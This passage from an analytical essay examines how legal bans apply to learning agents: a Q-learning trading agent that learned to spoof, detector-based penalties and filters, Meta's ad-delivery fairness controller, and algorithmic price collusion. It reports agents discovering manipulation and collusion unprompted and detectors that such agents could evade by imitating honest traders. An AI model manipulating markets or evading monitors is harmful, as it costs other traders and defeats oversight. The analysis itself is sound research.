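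Byrd points out a gap in this scheme. A human trader can hardly spoof by accident, but a learning agent might start spoofing because it pays best, even if its owner wanted only profit. Under the CFTC's guidance that may not be a violation, though it still costs other traders money. The agency has begun to consider such agents and scheduled a public forum on autonomous trading for 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for advice.

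### Intent in a table of action values

Byrd's agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Each entry Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and continuing from there. Seven yes-or-no conditions describe the state, such as whether the agent owns shares and whether it has unfilled orders. With six possible actions, the table holds at most 128 × 6 = 768 numbers. An entry might estimate the value of placing a bid while the agent owns shares and the price is too low to sell, but no entry represents a plan to cancel that bid.

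Ashton suggested in the 2020 position paper that an agent directly intends a state if its action causes the state and it aims at or desires it. The values that an RL agent attaches to states would then be evidence of its desires. Such evidence doesn't help much with spoofing, because cancelling a bid earns nothing by itself. It benefits the agent only by keeping it from buying shares it doesn't want.

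*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) derives a fuller definition of intent from criminal law, mainly English and American. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, could observe the result, could foresee by its own estimate that its action might cause the result, and aimed at it. The aim can be implicit, meaning the agent had another option that it estimated was less likely to cause the result.

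Two of these conditions cause problems here. Q-learning is model-free, so the agent does not estimate what its bid will cause. Ashton acknowledges this problem but argues that such agents plan implicitly, because the values of later states feed back into the values of earlier ones. The other condition, implicit aim, is too broad. A trader who places no order has nothing to cancel, so placing any order makes a cancellation more likely than doing nothing. If the trader also knows that orders sometimes go stale, every ordinary bid would count as placed with intent to cancel.

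Ashton's separate definition for acts that an agent will perform later suits cancellation better. It requires the agent to be committed now to doing the act if certain circumstances arise. A person's commitments are hard to prove, but anyone with access to a trained policy can run it from the moment of the bid and count how often it cancels. The count may still fail to separate spoofers from honest traders, since both follow conditional plans, with the honest trader cancelling if the bid goes out of date and the spoofer cancelling unless somebody accepts it first. Ashton notes that courts have been inconsistent on whether a conditional intention is enough for a crime.

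Another question is whose intent matters. Ashton discusses *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of the other's mistake. Because the programs were deterministic, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the relevant one. Nobody writes a learned policy line by line, so a court that took the same approach to Byrd's agent might find only that its programmer wanted to make money.

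### Testing an agent's reasons

A later definition concerns the reasons for an agent's choice. According to Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good. Their example is a woman who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth. For the agent's policy π and an alternative π̂, the condition is:

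E[ U | π ] ≤ E[ U | π̂, with the outcomes Y fixed as they would be under π ]

U is the agent's total utility. Y must be the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the inequality, which excludes side-effects. The definition also fixes outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent made a difference. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner was wrong on this point. Ward and colleagues show that under that definition, a video recommender would intend viewing only when the user has fallen asleep with the app running, a case the recommender cannot influence.

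The definition suggests a test for spoofing that can be run in a simulator. The experimenter raises the price artificially and checks whether the agent still places its bids. A spoofer would stop bidding because it could already sell at the higher price. A genuine buyer would stop if the experimenter instead gave it the shares. The test works well for detecting whether an agent bids to move the price, but the CFTC requires an intent to cancel, not an intent to move the price. Intent to cancel is harder to isolate this way because honest traders also have reasons to cancel.

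Ward and colleagues applied a version of the definition of intention based only on behaviour to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far end of the level. When experimenters placed the coin in front of one agent, it carried on to the end, so by this definition it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour.

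The behavioural version of the definition covers almost anything that responds to its surroundings. A thermostat turns off the heating when the room is already warm, so it would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues say that the definition is more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent, and it is doubtful that a table of 768 numbers resembles one closely enough. The experimenter's change can also have unplanned effects. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The addition named the explosive, and GPT-4 may not have recognized the instructions until then. A naive reading would instead conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

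Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), objects that a narrow definition of intent can classify unacceptable outcomes as side-effects. A man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money does not need the passengers to die. An English court can still convict him of murder, because he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the deaths are unintended, and so are the losses that a trading agent inflicts on others while pursuing its own profit.

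### A detector trained on one spoofer

Byrd avoided defining intent by training a classifier to recognize the pattern of orders that spoofing produces. Because public market data is anonymous and nobody can follow one trader's orders through it, Byrd used a simulated market. It contained 500 traders who bid partly at random, 500 who compared the price with a private valuation, and 10 fast traders who tried to predict price changes from the order book. A spoofer can directly mislead only these 10.

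Byrd added a hand-coded spoofer to the simulated market. It bought shares, placed bids, waited for the price to rise, then sold the shares and cancelled the bids. Byrd simulated 1,160 trading days, 200 of them with this program in an honest mode, and split each trader's actions into blocks of twenty, which gave 2,611,707 blocks. Byrd labelled 84,666 of them (about 3.2%) "spoofing" because they came from the program while it was spoofing.

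The final detector, written Θ, is a small neural network that gives each block a score between 0 and 1. For each action, it receives only whether the trader placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. Byrd left out price and size because they did not improve accuracy. In testing, the network missed one spoofing block out of roughly 17,000 and wrongly flagged 36 others.

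This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because all the spoofing examples came from one program with one routine, so the network could do well by recognizing that program. The network also doesn't see order sizes, so it cannot distinguish a bid for one share from a bid for 2,500, although only the larger bid is likely to mislead anyone.

### An agent that learned to spoof

Byrd then replaced the scripted spoofer with the Q-learning agent, which could buy immediately, place bids slightly below the current price, refresh or cancel those bids, sell, or wait. Its reward was the profit or loss each time it sold its shares, less a small fee for every request to the exchange, with nothing added to favour spoofing.

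After ten simulated days of training, the agent earned an average of $61,764 a day when its waiting bids were for 2,500 shares, and $120,997 when they were for 1,500. Its detector score averaged 0.755 across all the bid sizes Byrd tried. A fixed spoofing policy built from the same actions scored 0.842, and a fixed honest policy scored 0.000. A restricted learner that could only buy, sell or wait scored almost exactly zero and earned $405.

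Byrd had checked beforehand that these actions were sufficient for spoofing, and had chosen the size of the bids. The agent only had to learn when to use each action, and profit alone was enough to lead it to spoof.

### The detector as a penalty and as a filter

Byrd's first remedy reduces the reward for a profitable sale according to the score of the agent's last twenty actions:

r′ = r × [1 − Θ]

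If a sale earns 100 and the score is 0.75, the agent receives 25. This deduction grows with the profit, unlike the sales agent's fixed penalty, which became too small when profits rose. But it can still be too weak. At the average score of 0.755, the agent keeps 24.5% of its reward, which would leave about $15,100 of the unconstrained agent's $61,764, or 29 times the honest policy's profit. This comparison is rough because the score at the time of a sale may be higher than the average. Byrd leaves losing sales unchanged because the formula would shrink their losses and so favour failed spoofing.

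The second remedy leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Normally the agent picks actions at random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power Q, so that it prefers actions with higher values. The filter adds each possible action to the agent's last nineteen, calculates the resulting score Θ(*a*), and rescales the action's value:

P(*a* | *s*) = exp( Q(*s*, *a*) [1 − Θ(*a*)] ) / Σⱼ exp( Q(*s*, *j*) [1 − Θ(*j*)] )

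The denominator sums over all available actions *j*, so the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows average results, with money in dollars. The last column gives the average for the traders who relied on the order book, except the fastest of them, whose results Byrd reports separately.

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Order-book traders' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
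| Fixed spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Unconstrained learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learner with penalized reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Learner with filtered actions | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the penalized and filtered agents made good profits without learning to spoof. How much profit they gave up is uncertain, because the comparison uses the unconstrained learner's profit only for bids of 2,500 shares, while its score covers every bid size. The unconstrained learner's profit ranged from $23,644 to $120,997 across the sizes tested.

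The penalized and filtered agents did behave differently from the unconstrained learner. The unconstrained learner suffered rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks probably occurred when another trader accepted its deceptive bids. The other agents had no such losses, and order-book traders lost only about a ninth as much alongside them as alongside the unconstrained learner.

### Whether the filtered agent still spoofed

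Byrd acknowledges that the experiment equates spoofing with a high detector score. But Byrd used the same detector to train the agent and to evaluate it. An agent would score low if it stopped spoofing, but also if it misled traders in a way that differed from the scripted one. A second detector, trained on other spoofers and not used to train the agent, would help distinguish these cases. Byrd recommends using several detectors together and cites work by Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman, who in 2020 trained a spoofer to evade detection by imitating a market maker, a trader who routinely offers both to buy and to sell.

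The other traders' losses are a useful check because they don't depend on the detector. Order-book traders lost about fifty times as much when trading alongside the filtered agent as alongside the honest policy. The filtered agent's detector score was 95% lower than the fixed spoofing policy's, but the traders' losses were only 47% lower.

Large losses don't prove spoofing, though. The honest policy trades immediately and never leaves a bid waiting on the book, and the restricted learner couldn't leave one. An agent that can leave bids waiting may buy more cheaply and lawfully earn more at other traders' expense, but the experiment has no honest trader with that ability for comparison. Byrd could run a test in the spirit of Ward and colleagues by rerunning the simulation with the filtered agent's waiting bids hidden from the other traders. If most of the profit disappeared, it must have come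 from their reaction to those bids.

The filter's formula also fails for negative values, because shrinking them towards zero makes the actions more attractive. Suppose the agent can place a bid with a value of −2 or wait with a value of −0.5. Without the filter, it places the bid 18% of the time. If the detector scores the bid 0.9 and waiting 0, the filter raises the bid's value to −0.2, and the agent places it 57% of the time. Values can turn negative when an action tends to lead to fees or sales at a loss. The low average scores suggest that this seldom mattered in Byrd's experiment, but in a market where most trades lose money, the filter could make spoofing more likely.

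Positive values cause a milder problem. Even a score of 1 only reduces an action's value to zero, so if waiting has a value of 2, the agent still takes the flagged action about 12% of the time, whereas a shield would block it. Multiplying the action's probability, rather than its value, by 1 − Θ and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 would correct both faults. In the example with negative values, the agent would then place the bid about 2% of the time, and a score of 1 would rule it out.

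### Other manipulation that agents have learned

Some researchers build the manipulation into the agent and use learning to refine it. The spoofer in Gu and colleagues' simulations always places a deceptive bid for 200 units and uses RL only to choose the price at which it offers one unit for sale. Spoofing earned much less in highly liquid markets, where traders can easily buy or sell large amounts without moving the price, and the spoofers there behaved more like regular traders. An agent that looks harmless in one simulated market may therefore manipulate another.

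Other agents have learned to manipulate markets with less help. Gu and colleagues cite work by Megan Shearer and colleagues showing that RL agents could find ways to manipulate benchmarks when profit was their only goal. Benchmarks are published rates or indices that determine payments under other contracts. A trader who holds such contracts can accept small losses on trades that shift the benchmark and gain more on the contracts. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), by Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel Garcia-Arenas, uses historical data to study when market makers that learn fall into manipulative patterns unintentionally.

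*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies manipulation that involves no deceptive orders. Its simulated agent trades over 21 steps and must begin and end with no shares. Each trade moves the price permanently, in proportion to the number of shares raised to the power 0.1. Ten purchases of one share each therefore raise the price by ten units, but a single sale of ten shares lowers it by only about 1.26 units. A trader can profit from a form of "pump and dump", buying gradually and then selling everything at once, as long as the extra cost of a large sale is not too high.

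The agent received only its current holdings, the time and the price. After 500 training rounds, it bought during the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last step. Its profit depended on volatility, the size of the random price movements. At a realistic level, based on Microsoft's share price in 2018, the agent made no statistically significant profit in 1,000 trials, and neither did an optimizer given the market's exact equations. At less than a fifth of that volatility, the agent made a small but significant profit. It also beat a conventional method that was given the right equations but had to estimate their parameters, even when that method had ten times as much data. When volatility was lower still, the conventional method with the larger dataset beat the agent.

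The agent may have discovered less than these results suggest. Tsaknaki and colleagues print a reward formula that adds the price times the number of shares bought, so it rewards the agent for buying at each step, and the rules then force the agent to sell at the end. When they reversed the sign, the agent sold first instead. Either direction can be profitable in this market, but the reward encouraged steady trading in one direction whether or not the agent had learned anything about its effect on the price.

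The spoofing ban requires an intent to cancel, so it would not apply to pump and dump, where every order is meant to go through. The separate US provisions against manipulation might apply. Removing an agent's ability to cancel orders, as Byrd did with the restricted learner, would prevent spoofing but not pump and dump. Byrd's detector would also be a poor safeguard, since its training examples of misconduct came only from a spoofer.

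## Discrimination in housing ads: a legal settlement turned into a reward

The ban on spoofing depends on what a trader intends, and a learned policy may not intend anything. The US Fair Housing Act, by contrast, has also covered discrimination that nobody intended. It prohibits discrimination in the sale, rental or financing of homes on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. Under a doctrine called disparate impact, a practice can violate the Act because it harms a protected group more than others.

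Disparate impact looks like a promising prohibition for a learning agent because a computer can count outcomes more easily than it can detect intentions. However, a count of who saw a housing ad suggests discrimination only when compared with a baseline of who should have seen it. In 2022, the US Justice Department and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled a lawsuit by agreeing on that baseline. Meta then trained an RL agent to bring the actual audience for its ads closer to it.

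### The lawsuit

Unequal outcomes are not automatically unlawful. In 2013, the Department of Housing and Urban Development set out a test for disparate impact (HUD, 2026). The person suing first has to show that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The defendant can then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate interest, and the person suing can reply that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest too. According to Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026), the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Act covers disparate impact but required a strong causal connection between the practice and the effect.

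Online advertising can produce such an effect even when the advertiser excludes nobody. Suppose a landlord asks Facebook to advertise a flat to every adult in a city. The budget is too small to reach them all, so Facebook's software picks the people most likely to respond. If most of those who clicked on similar advertisements were white, the software may show this one mainly to white users.

The government's complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to determine who received housing advertisements. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc* summarizes the settlement, which a court approved on 27 June 2022. Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act. It also stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found users similar to other users, and agreed to develop what became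 the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

### How the settlement measures a disparity

The settlement compares two groups of people. An advertisement's *eligible audience* consists of the users who fit the advertiser's targeting criteria and have seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta in the last thirty days. Its *actual audience* consists of the eligible users who have seen this particular advertisement. The calculation uses impressions, where one impression is one showing of an advertisement to one user. For a demographic group *g*:

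Eligible ratio(*g*) = impressions of all ads received by eligible users in *g* ÷ impressions of all ads received by all eligible users

Delivery ratio(*g*) = impressions of this ad received by users in *g* ÷ all impressions of this ad

Variance = ½ Σ over *g* of | Eligible ratio(*g*) − Delivery ratio(*g*) |

The first ratio covers the last thirty days. If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, but men receive 40% of the ad's impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's impressions from women to men to match the baseline. The formula halves the sum because it counts each misplaced impression twice, as a surplus for one group and a shortfall for the other. This "variance" is not the variance used in statistics.

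The parties set targets for *coverage*, the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance stays within a limit. They didn't require zero variance, or even low variance for every advertisement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists the targets.

| Size of advertisement | Gender within 5% | Gender within 10% | Estimated race within 5% | Estimated race within 10% |
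|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more impressions | 78.3% | 90.2% | 56.8% | 80.1% |
| 1,000 or more impressions | 84.5% | 91.7% | 61.0% | 81.0% |

The Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023 and gave Meta until the end of that year to reach 91.7% for sex and 81.0% for estimated race. Almost one in five of the larger advertisements could therefore exceed the 10% limit for race. The government agreed to this allowance when it settled its lawsuit against Meta, whereas a headphone seller has no legal basis for allowing a share of its pitches to be unfair.

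### An agent that adjusts bids

Meta chooses advertisements by auction. Each time a user is about to reach an advertising slot, the advertisements that could fill it compete on a total bid. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta's engineers added a multiplier to it:

total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality bid

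The quality bid reflects the user's experience of the advertisement. Suppose a housing advertisement has an advertiser's bid of 4 and a quality bid of 1, and its strongest rival has a total of 6. The housing advertisement loses, 5 to 6. A multiplier of 1.5 on the advertiser's bid raises its total to 7, and it wins.

An RL agent, which Meta calls a controller, decides when to apply the multiplier. Its state consists of a user embedding and the sign of the variance. The embedding is a list of numbers that summarizes the user's behaviour, which a separate model learns from the advertisements people click on. Meta excluded inputs to that model that directly contained or were derived from protected characteristics. The sign of the variance shows whether each group has so far received more or less than its eligible share. The agent can either raise the bid or leave it alone. It always uses the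 same multiplier, which is large enough to have put a housing advertisement at the top in about 40% of past auctions.

The agent receives its reward after a batch of impressions. Each impression to a group below its share adds 1, and each impression to a group above its share subtracts 1. If women were below their share and seven of the next ten impressions went to women, the reward is 7 − 3 = 4.

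The controller receives only the total reward for a batch of impressions, not the contribution of each one. Timmaraju and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to score each impression so that the scores in a batch add up to the batch's reward. The trained controller raises the bid whenever the predicted score is positive. This method can be simpler than Q-learning, which Byrd used for the trading agent, because raising one bid does not change which user comes next.

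The VRS never receives an individual's race or gender, but to predict the score well, its network has to estimate from a user's behaviour whether that user belongs to the under-served group. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) describes one safeguard against this, which is to add random noise to the group totals so that the system cannot learn individuals' demographics "with high fidelity". The total error from the noise grows more slowly than the number of impressions, so after a hundred batches the relative error is about a tenth of what it was after one.

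Meta doesn't have users' self-reported race, so it estimates race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and postcodes into a probability for each racial group. Imana and colleagues report that Meta assigns each user to the most probable group, with a threshold of 50%. Someone with a 55% probability of being white and a 45% probability of being Black would therefore count as white.

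Meta trained separate controllers for gender and race and combines their decisions with a hand-written rule, which raises the bid only if both controllers select a raise. A second version of the system replaced the option of leaving the bid unchanged with lowering it, by enough that the advertisement would have come last in about 85% of past auctions. If that version works as the engineers describe it, it also lowers the bid when the controllers disagree. If an advertisement had reached too few women and too few Black users, the system would then bid less to show it to a Black man, because only the race controller would select a raise.

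The reward also differs from the settlement's targets, which depend on the size of the variance. The reward uses only the variance's sign, so the controller gets the same reward for correcting a gap of 1% as one of 30%. Neither the reward nor the targets include how many people an advertisement reaches or what the advertiser pays.

### Meta's own tests

Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions in a simulator that reran auctions from Meta's logs, then for two weeks on the live system against a control group. They measured the share of housing ads with a variance above 10%, counting only ads with at least 300 impressions. The table shows how far that share fell.

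| Version | Test | Gender | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise only | Simulation | 84.08% | 50.79% |
| Raise or lower | Simulation | 92.25% | 67.68% |
| Raise only | Live | 53.77% | 30.45% |
| Raise or lower | Live | 76.36% | 53.95% |

The live results were weaker than the simulated ones in every case. The engineers attributed this to the live system's computing overhead and to a simulator that imitated the auctions imperfectly. Estimated race was consistently harder to balance than gender, which is not surprising, since there were four groups instead of two and each person's group was a guess.

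These are relative reductions, so we can't tell from them whether the system would have met the settlement's targets. If 40 in every 100 ads had started above the limit for race, a 53.95% reduction would leave about 18, which would just meet the target. If 60 had started above it, about 28 would remain, and Meta would miss the target.

### What the terms permit

Imana and other academic researchers first looked for ways to satisfy the settlement without helping anyone find a home. The simplest relies on counting impressions rather than people. If an algorithm shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each account for half the impressions. When the eligible ratio is 50/50, the variance is zero, even though the ad has reached a hundred times as many men as women.

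Coverage has a similar weakness because it counts advertisements regardless of their size. One with a thousand impressions counts the same as one with a million, so Meta could meet the target by concentrating on small campaigns and letting the largest ones miss the limit. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using nearly 33,000 political advertisements from Meta's public library, assuming that housing campaigns vary in size in much the same way. The terms allow 19% of advertisements to exceed the 10% limit for race. If these were chosen at random, they would account for about 19% of impressions, but the largest 19% would account for 78.9%. The researchers have no evidence that Meta took advantage of this, but they recommend separate coverage targets for campaigns of different sizes.

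The third weakness is levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off. An advertisement that reaches 600 women and 400 men can be balanced by showing it to 200 fewer women. The version of the VRS that can lower bids did best in Meta's tests, but lowering bids is also the most direct way to level down.

### Paired advertisements with and without the system

Imana and colleagues then tested the VRS as ordinary advertisers. This mattered because Guidehouse, the firm that reviews compliance under the settlement, recalculates variance from Meta's figures and doesn't run its own ads.

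The researchers ran each ad twice, once declared as housing and once not, because Meta applies the VRS to ads declared as housing. Meta's rules forbid running a housing ad undeclared, so they instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They expected the hair product ad to reach mostly Black women and the golf ad mostly white men. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. They drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and gender, and included equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Six ads, two characteristics and three sets of audiences gave 36 pairs.

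The system reduced variance. For race, all 18 undeclared copies had variance above 10%, while all 18 declared copies were below 10% and 15 of them were below 5%. Gender variance needed little correction, because 15 of the 18 undeclared copies were already below 5%.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the declared copies. That is partly circular, since any set of results tends to be close to its own average. But they could also check the estimate against the audiences Meta matched to accounts from the uploaded lists. Meta could match some groups more often than others, and the matched audiences were about 43% Black and 57% white, close to the declared copies' average of 42% and 58%.

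Alongside this improvement, declared copies reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached. These two figures are largely the same finding, because both copies had the same budget. In four of the six comparisons that used the hair advertisement, both groups being compared saw less of it, which is a clear case of levelling down.

The comparison may not isolate the effect of the VRS. The two copies of each advertisement had to be shown to different audiences so that they would not bid against each other, and they may have faced different competitors. The comparison also assumes that declaring an advertisement as housing affects its delivery only through the VRS. Even so, one would expect this result from a reward that gives no credit for reaching more people. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the VRS not reduce the total number of impressions,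 which would be a second constraint in the terms used for the sales agent.

Meta had also promised to extend the VRS to employment and credit advertisements, where the settlement set no targets. Black users received 43–44% of the hair advertisement's impressions when the researchers declared it as housing, 55–60% when they declared it as employment or credit, and 60–65% when they declared nothing. On this evidence, the voluntary extension changed delivery much less than the housing version did, possibly because Meta set a looser limit.

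### Splitting the budget

To test whether the cost was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a method with no learning. They divided the $20 into four campaigns of $5, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under the VRS. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every measured group, at a lower cost per person.

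This is good evidence that the VRS is not the cheapest way to balance an audience. It is weaker evidence for budget-splitting itself, because the researchers compared it with the VRS, not ordinary delivery, and part of the gain may come from turning the VRS off. They also warn that equal spending doesn't guarantee equal impressions.

Few advertisers could copy the method. The researchers could sort people by race because they had voter records, but the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers any targeting option that directly describes a protected characteristic. Meta could split budgets itself, using the race estimates it already makes. But it would then be openly sorting people by estimated race to decide who sees a housing ad, which the VRS at least appears to avoid.

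### Who counts as eligible

The result of the variance formula depends on the baseline. Timmaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline could come from a population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. They chose the advertiser's own audience because Meta already restricts how housing advertisers can target people, and because the ranking software doesn't affect whom the advertiser targets. This makes it a sensible baseline for testing whether the software adds a disparity.

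The VRS does not correct a disparity already present in the advertiser's audience. Suppose 40% of a city's residents are Black, and a landlord uploads a list of former customers of whom 10% are Black. If the list members see equal numbers of advertisements, 10% of the impressions go to Black users and the variance is zero. Measured against the city's population, it would be 0.30. This matters in practice because Meta announced in *Version 22.0*, a set of notes for software developers, that planned restrictions on such lists for US housing advertisers "will not proceed". The voter lists in the paired tests show the same effect on a smaller scale. They were half Black when the researchers uploaded them but about 43% Black after Meta matched them to accounts, and the VRS then treated 43% as the correct share.

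Because the eligible ratio counts impressions, it also gives more weight to people who spend more time on Meta's services. If an audience has 100 men who each saw 300 ads in the last month and 100 women who each saw 200, the eligible ratio is 60/40. An ad shown equally often to men and women would then have a variance of 0.10.

The baseline can support two definitions of fairness that researchers usually treat as competing. Timmaraju and colleagues explain that if targeting works like a qualification, matching the eligible audience gives equally qualified people an equal chance of seeing the advertisement. If targeting is only a rough guess at who might be interested, the same match gives groups equal shares whether or not their members are qualified. The calculation is the same in both cases, so which definition it satisfies depends on how one interprets the advertiser's criteria.

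The number leaves out other parts of the law entirely. The Supreme Court requires a strong causal link between a practice and a disparity, but Meta describes the VRS as reducing variance "no matter the cause". A defendant in court can also justify a disparity, but the formula has no term for justifications.

The VRS covers only two protected characteristics, race and gender. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, objects that it does not protect people from discrimination based on disability, national origin or a combination of traits. Disability accounted for more than 55% of the housing discrimination complaints in the *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) by the National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group. Those complaints cover housing in general, not just advertising, and the group had no data from HUD. The formula itself can miss discrimination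 based on combined traits. If an ad goes only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, it can have a variance of zero for both race and gender even though no Black women see it.

The settlement still has advantages over the usual approach, in which a developer formalizing a prohibition has to choose the proxy alone. Here the government negotiated the proxy, a court approved the settlement, and the definitions are public enough for outsiders to criticize. But the legal judgment about who ought to see a housing ad lies in the definition of the eligible audience, which the controller cannot correct. A settlement also binds only its parties. If somebody else sued Meta over its housing ads, meeting the coverage targets might help Meta's defence, but it would not decide the case.

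### After the oversight period

The settlement required Meta to send regular compliance reports to Guidehouse and the government. That review and the court's oversight were both due to end on 27 June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs the VRS. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded on 9 July that Meta still required housing advertisers to declare their advertisements and accept limited targeting. The declaration activates the VRS, but Meta could keep the requirement and switch the system off.

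By then the federal government had turned against the doctrine. Executive Order 14281, issued in 2025, directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, as Harrold (2026) describes in *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department took a similar step in June 2026, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department did so in July.

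For housing, the change is less complete. In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its disparate-impact rule under the Fair Housing Act and leave the question to the courts. In August, when that proposal was still not final, HUD (2026) also proposed to amend its Title VI regulations. Deleting the rule would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. HUD can still choose which cases to pursue, and the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that HUD has decided to prioritize intentional discrimination.

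HUD's main argument for amending its Title VI regulations is that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. HUD also argues that liability for unequal outcomes pushes organizations to monitor race and adjust their decisions until outcomes balance across racial groups. It concludes that "the law seems to both forbid and require the same conduct". HUD is writing about recipients of federal money, but its description fits the VRS well, since the system estimates race, measures the imbalance and changes bids to reduce it. A defender of the VRS could reply that the ranking software was already treating racial groups differently, and that nobody can detect or correct this without measuring race. The two sides are again disagreeing about the baseline, meaning which delivery pattern counts as neutral.

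Some states still take the older view. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general affirmed in guidance that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing and other fields, according to NFHA (2026). A state could therefore press Meta to keep correcting its ad delivery while the federal housing department considers such corrections legally suspect.

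## Price collusion: a prohibition on what agents would do, not on what they charge

Meta could calculate its variance from records of who had seen an ad, but price records alone can't show whether two shops colluded. Both may charge a high price because each would punish the other for a discount, or because neither owner ever thought of charging less. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what one shop would do if the other cut its price, and the records may not include any price cuts.

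### Agreements and tacit coordination

US and EU competition law both forbid competitors to agree on prices. EU law also forbids "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement, though each firm may still adapt to what it sees its competitors doing. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) reports that older US rulings sometimes found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement, but that more recent ones require one. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which a few firms keep prices high by recognizing their shared interests, as "not in itself unlawful".

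Part of the reason is practical. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when setting prices.

If two pricing programs learn separately and settle on high prices without exchanging a message, there may be no agreement for a court to find.

### How a threat keeps prices high

Economists usually define collusion by the strategy behind a price. Firms collude if they keep prices above the competitive level by threatening to punish any firm that undercuts.

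Most research on pricing algorithms uses a model with two firms that each pay 1 to make a unit of their product. Customers move gradually towards the cheaper firm. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. With 100 potential customers, each firm earns 22.3 per period at the competitive price and 33.7 at the monopoly price.

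Suppose both firms charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66. It then earns 41.2 per period, about 7 more than before, until the other firm responds. If the other firm cuts its price to 1.47, the first can do no better than match it, and it then earns about 11 less per period than it did before its own cut. One period of retaliation therefore reduces the first firm's profit by more than one period of undercutting raised it.

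In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues put two learning agents into this model. The agents used Q-learning, as Byrd's trading agent did. Each chose among fifteen prices and saw only what both had charged in the previous period. They settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one agent to undercut the other for a single period, the other lowered its price too, and then both prices climbed back. The researchers interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment.

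### Forcing a price cut in a copied market

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, developed this experiment into an audit that also works for language models. They copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes, and in the copy they cut one agent's price by 10% for one period. Both versions then run with the same random seeds, so almost any difference between them comes from the cut. If both firms were charging 1.81, the cut lowers one firm's price to 1.63. The rival's response is 1.00 if it charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, and 0.00 if it charges 1.81 in both.

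Nobody can rewind two human managers to last Tuesday and make one of them offer a discount. With software, this is fairly easy.

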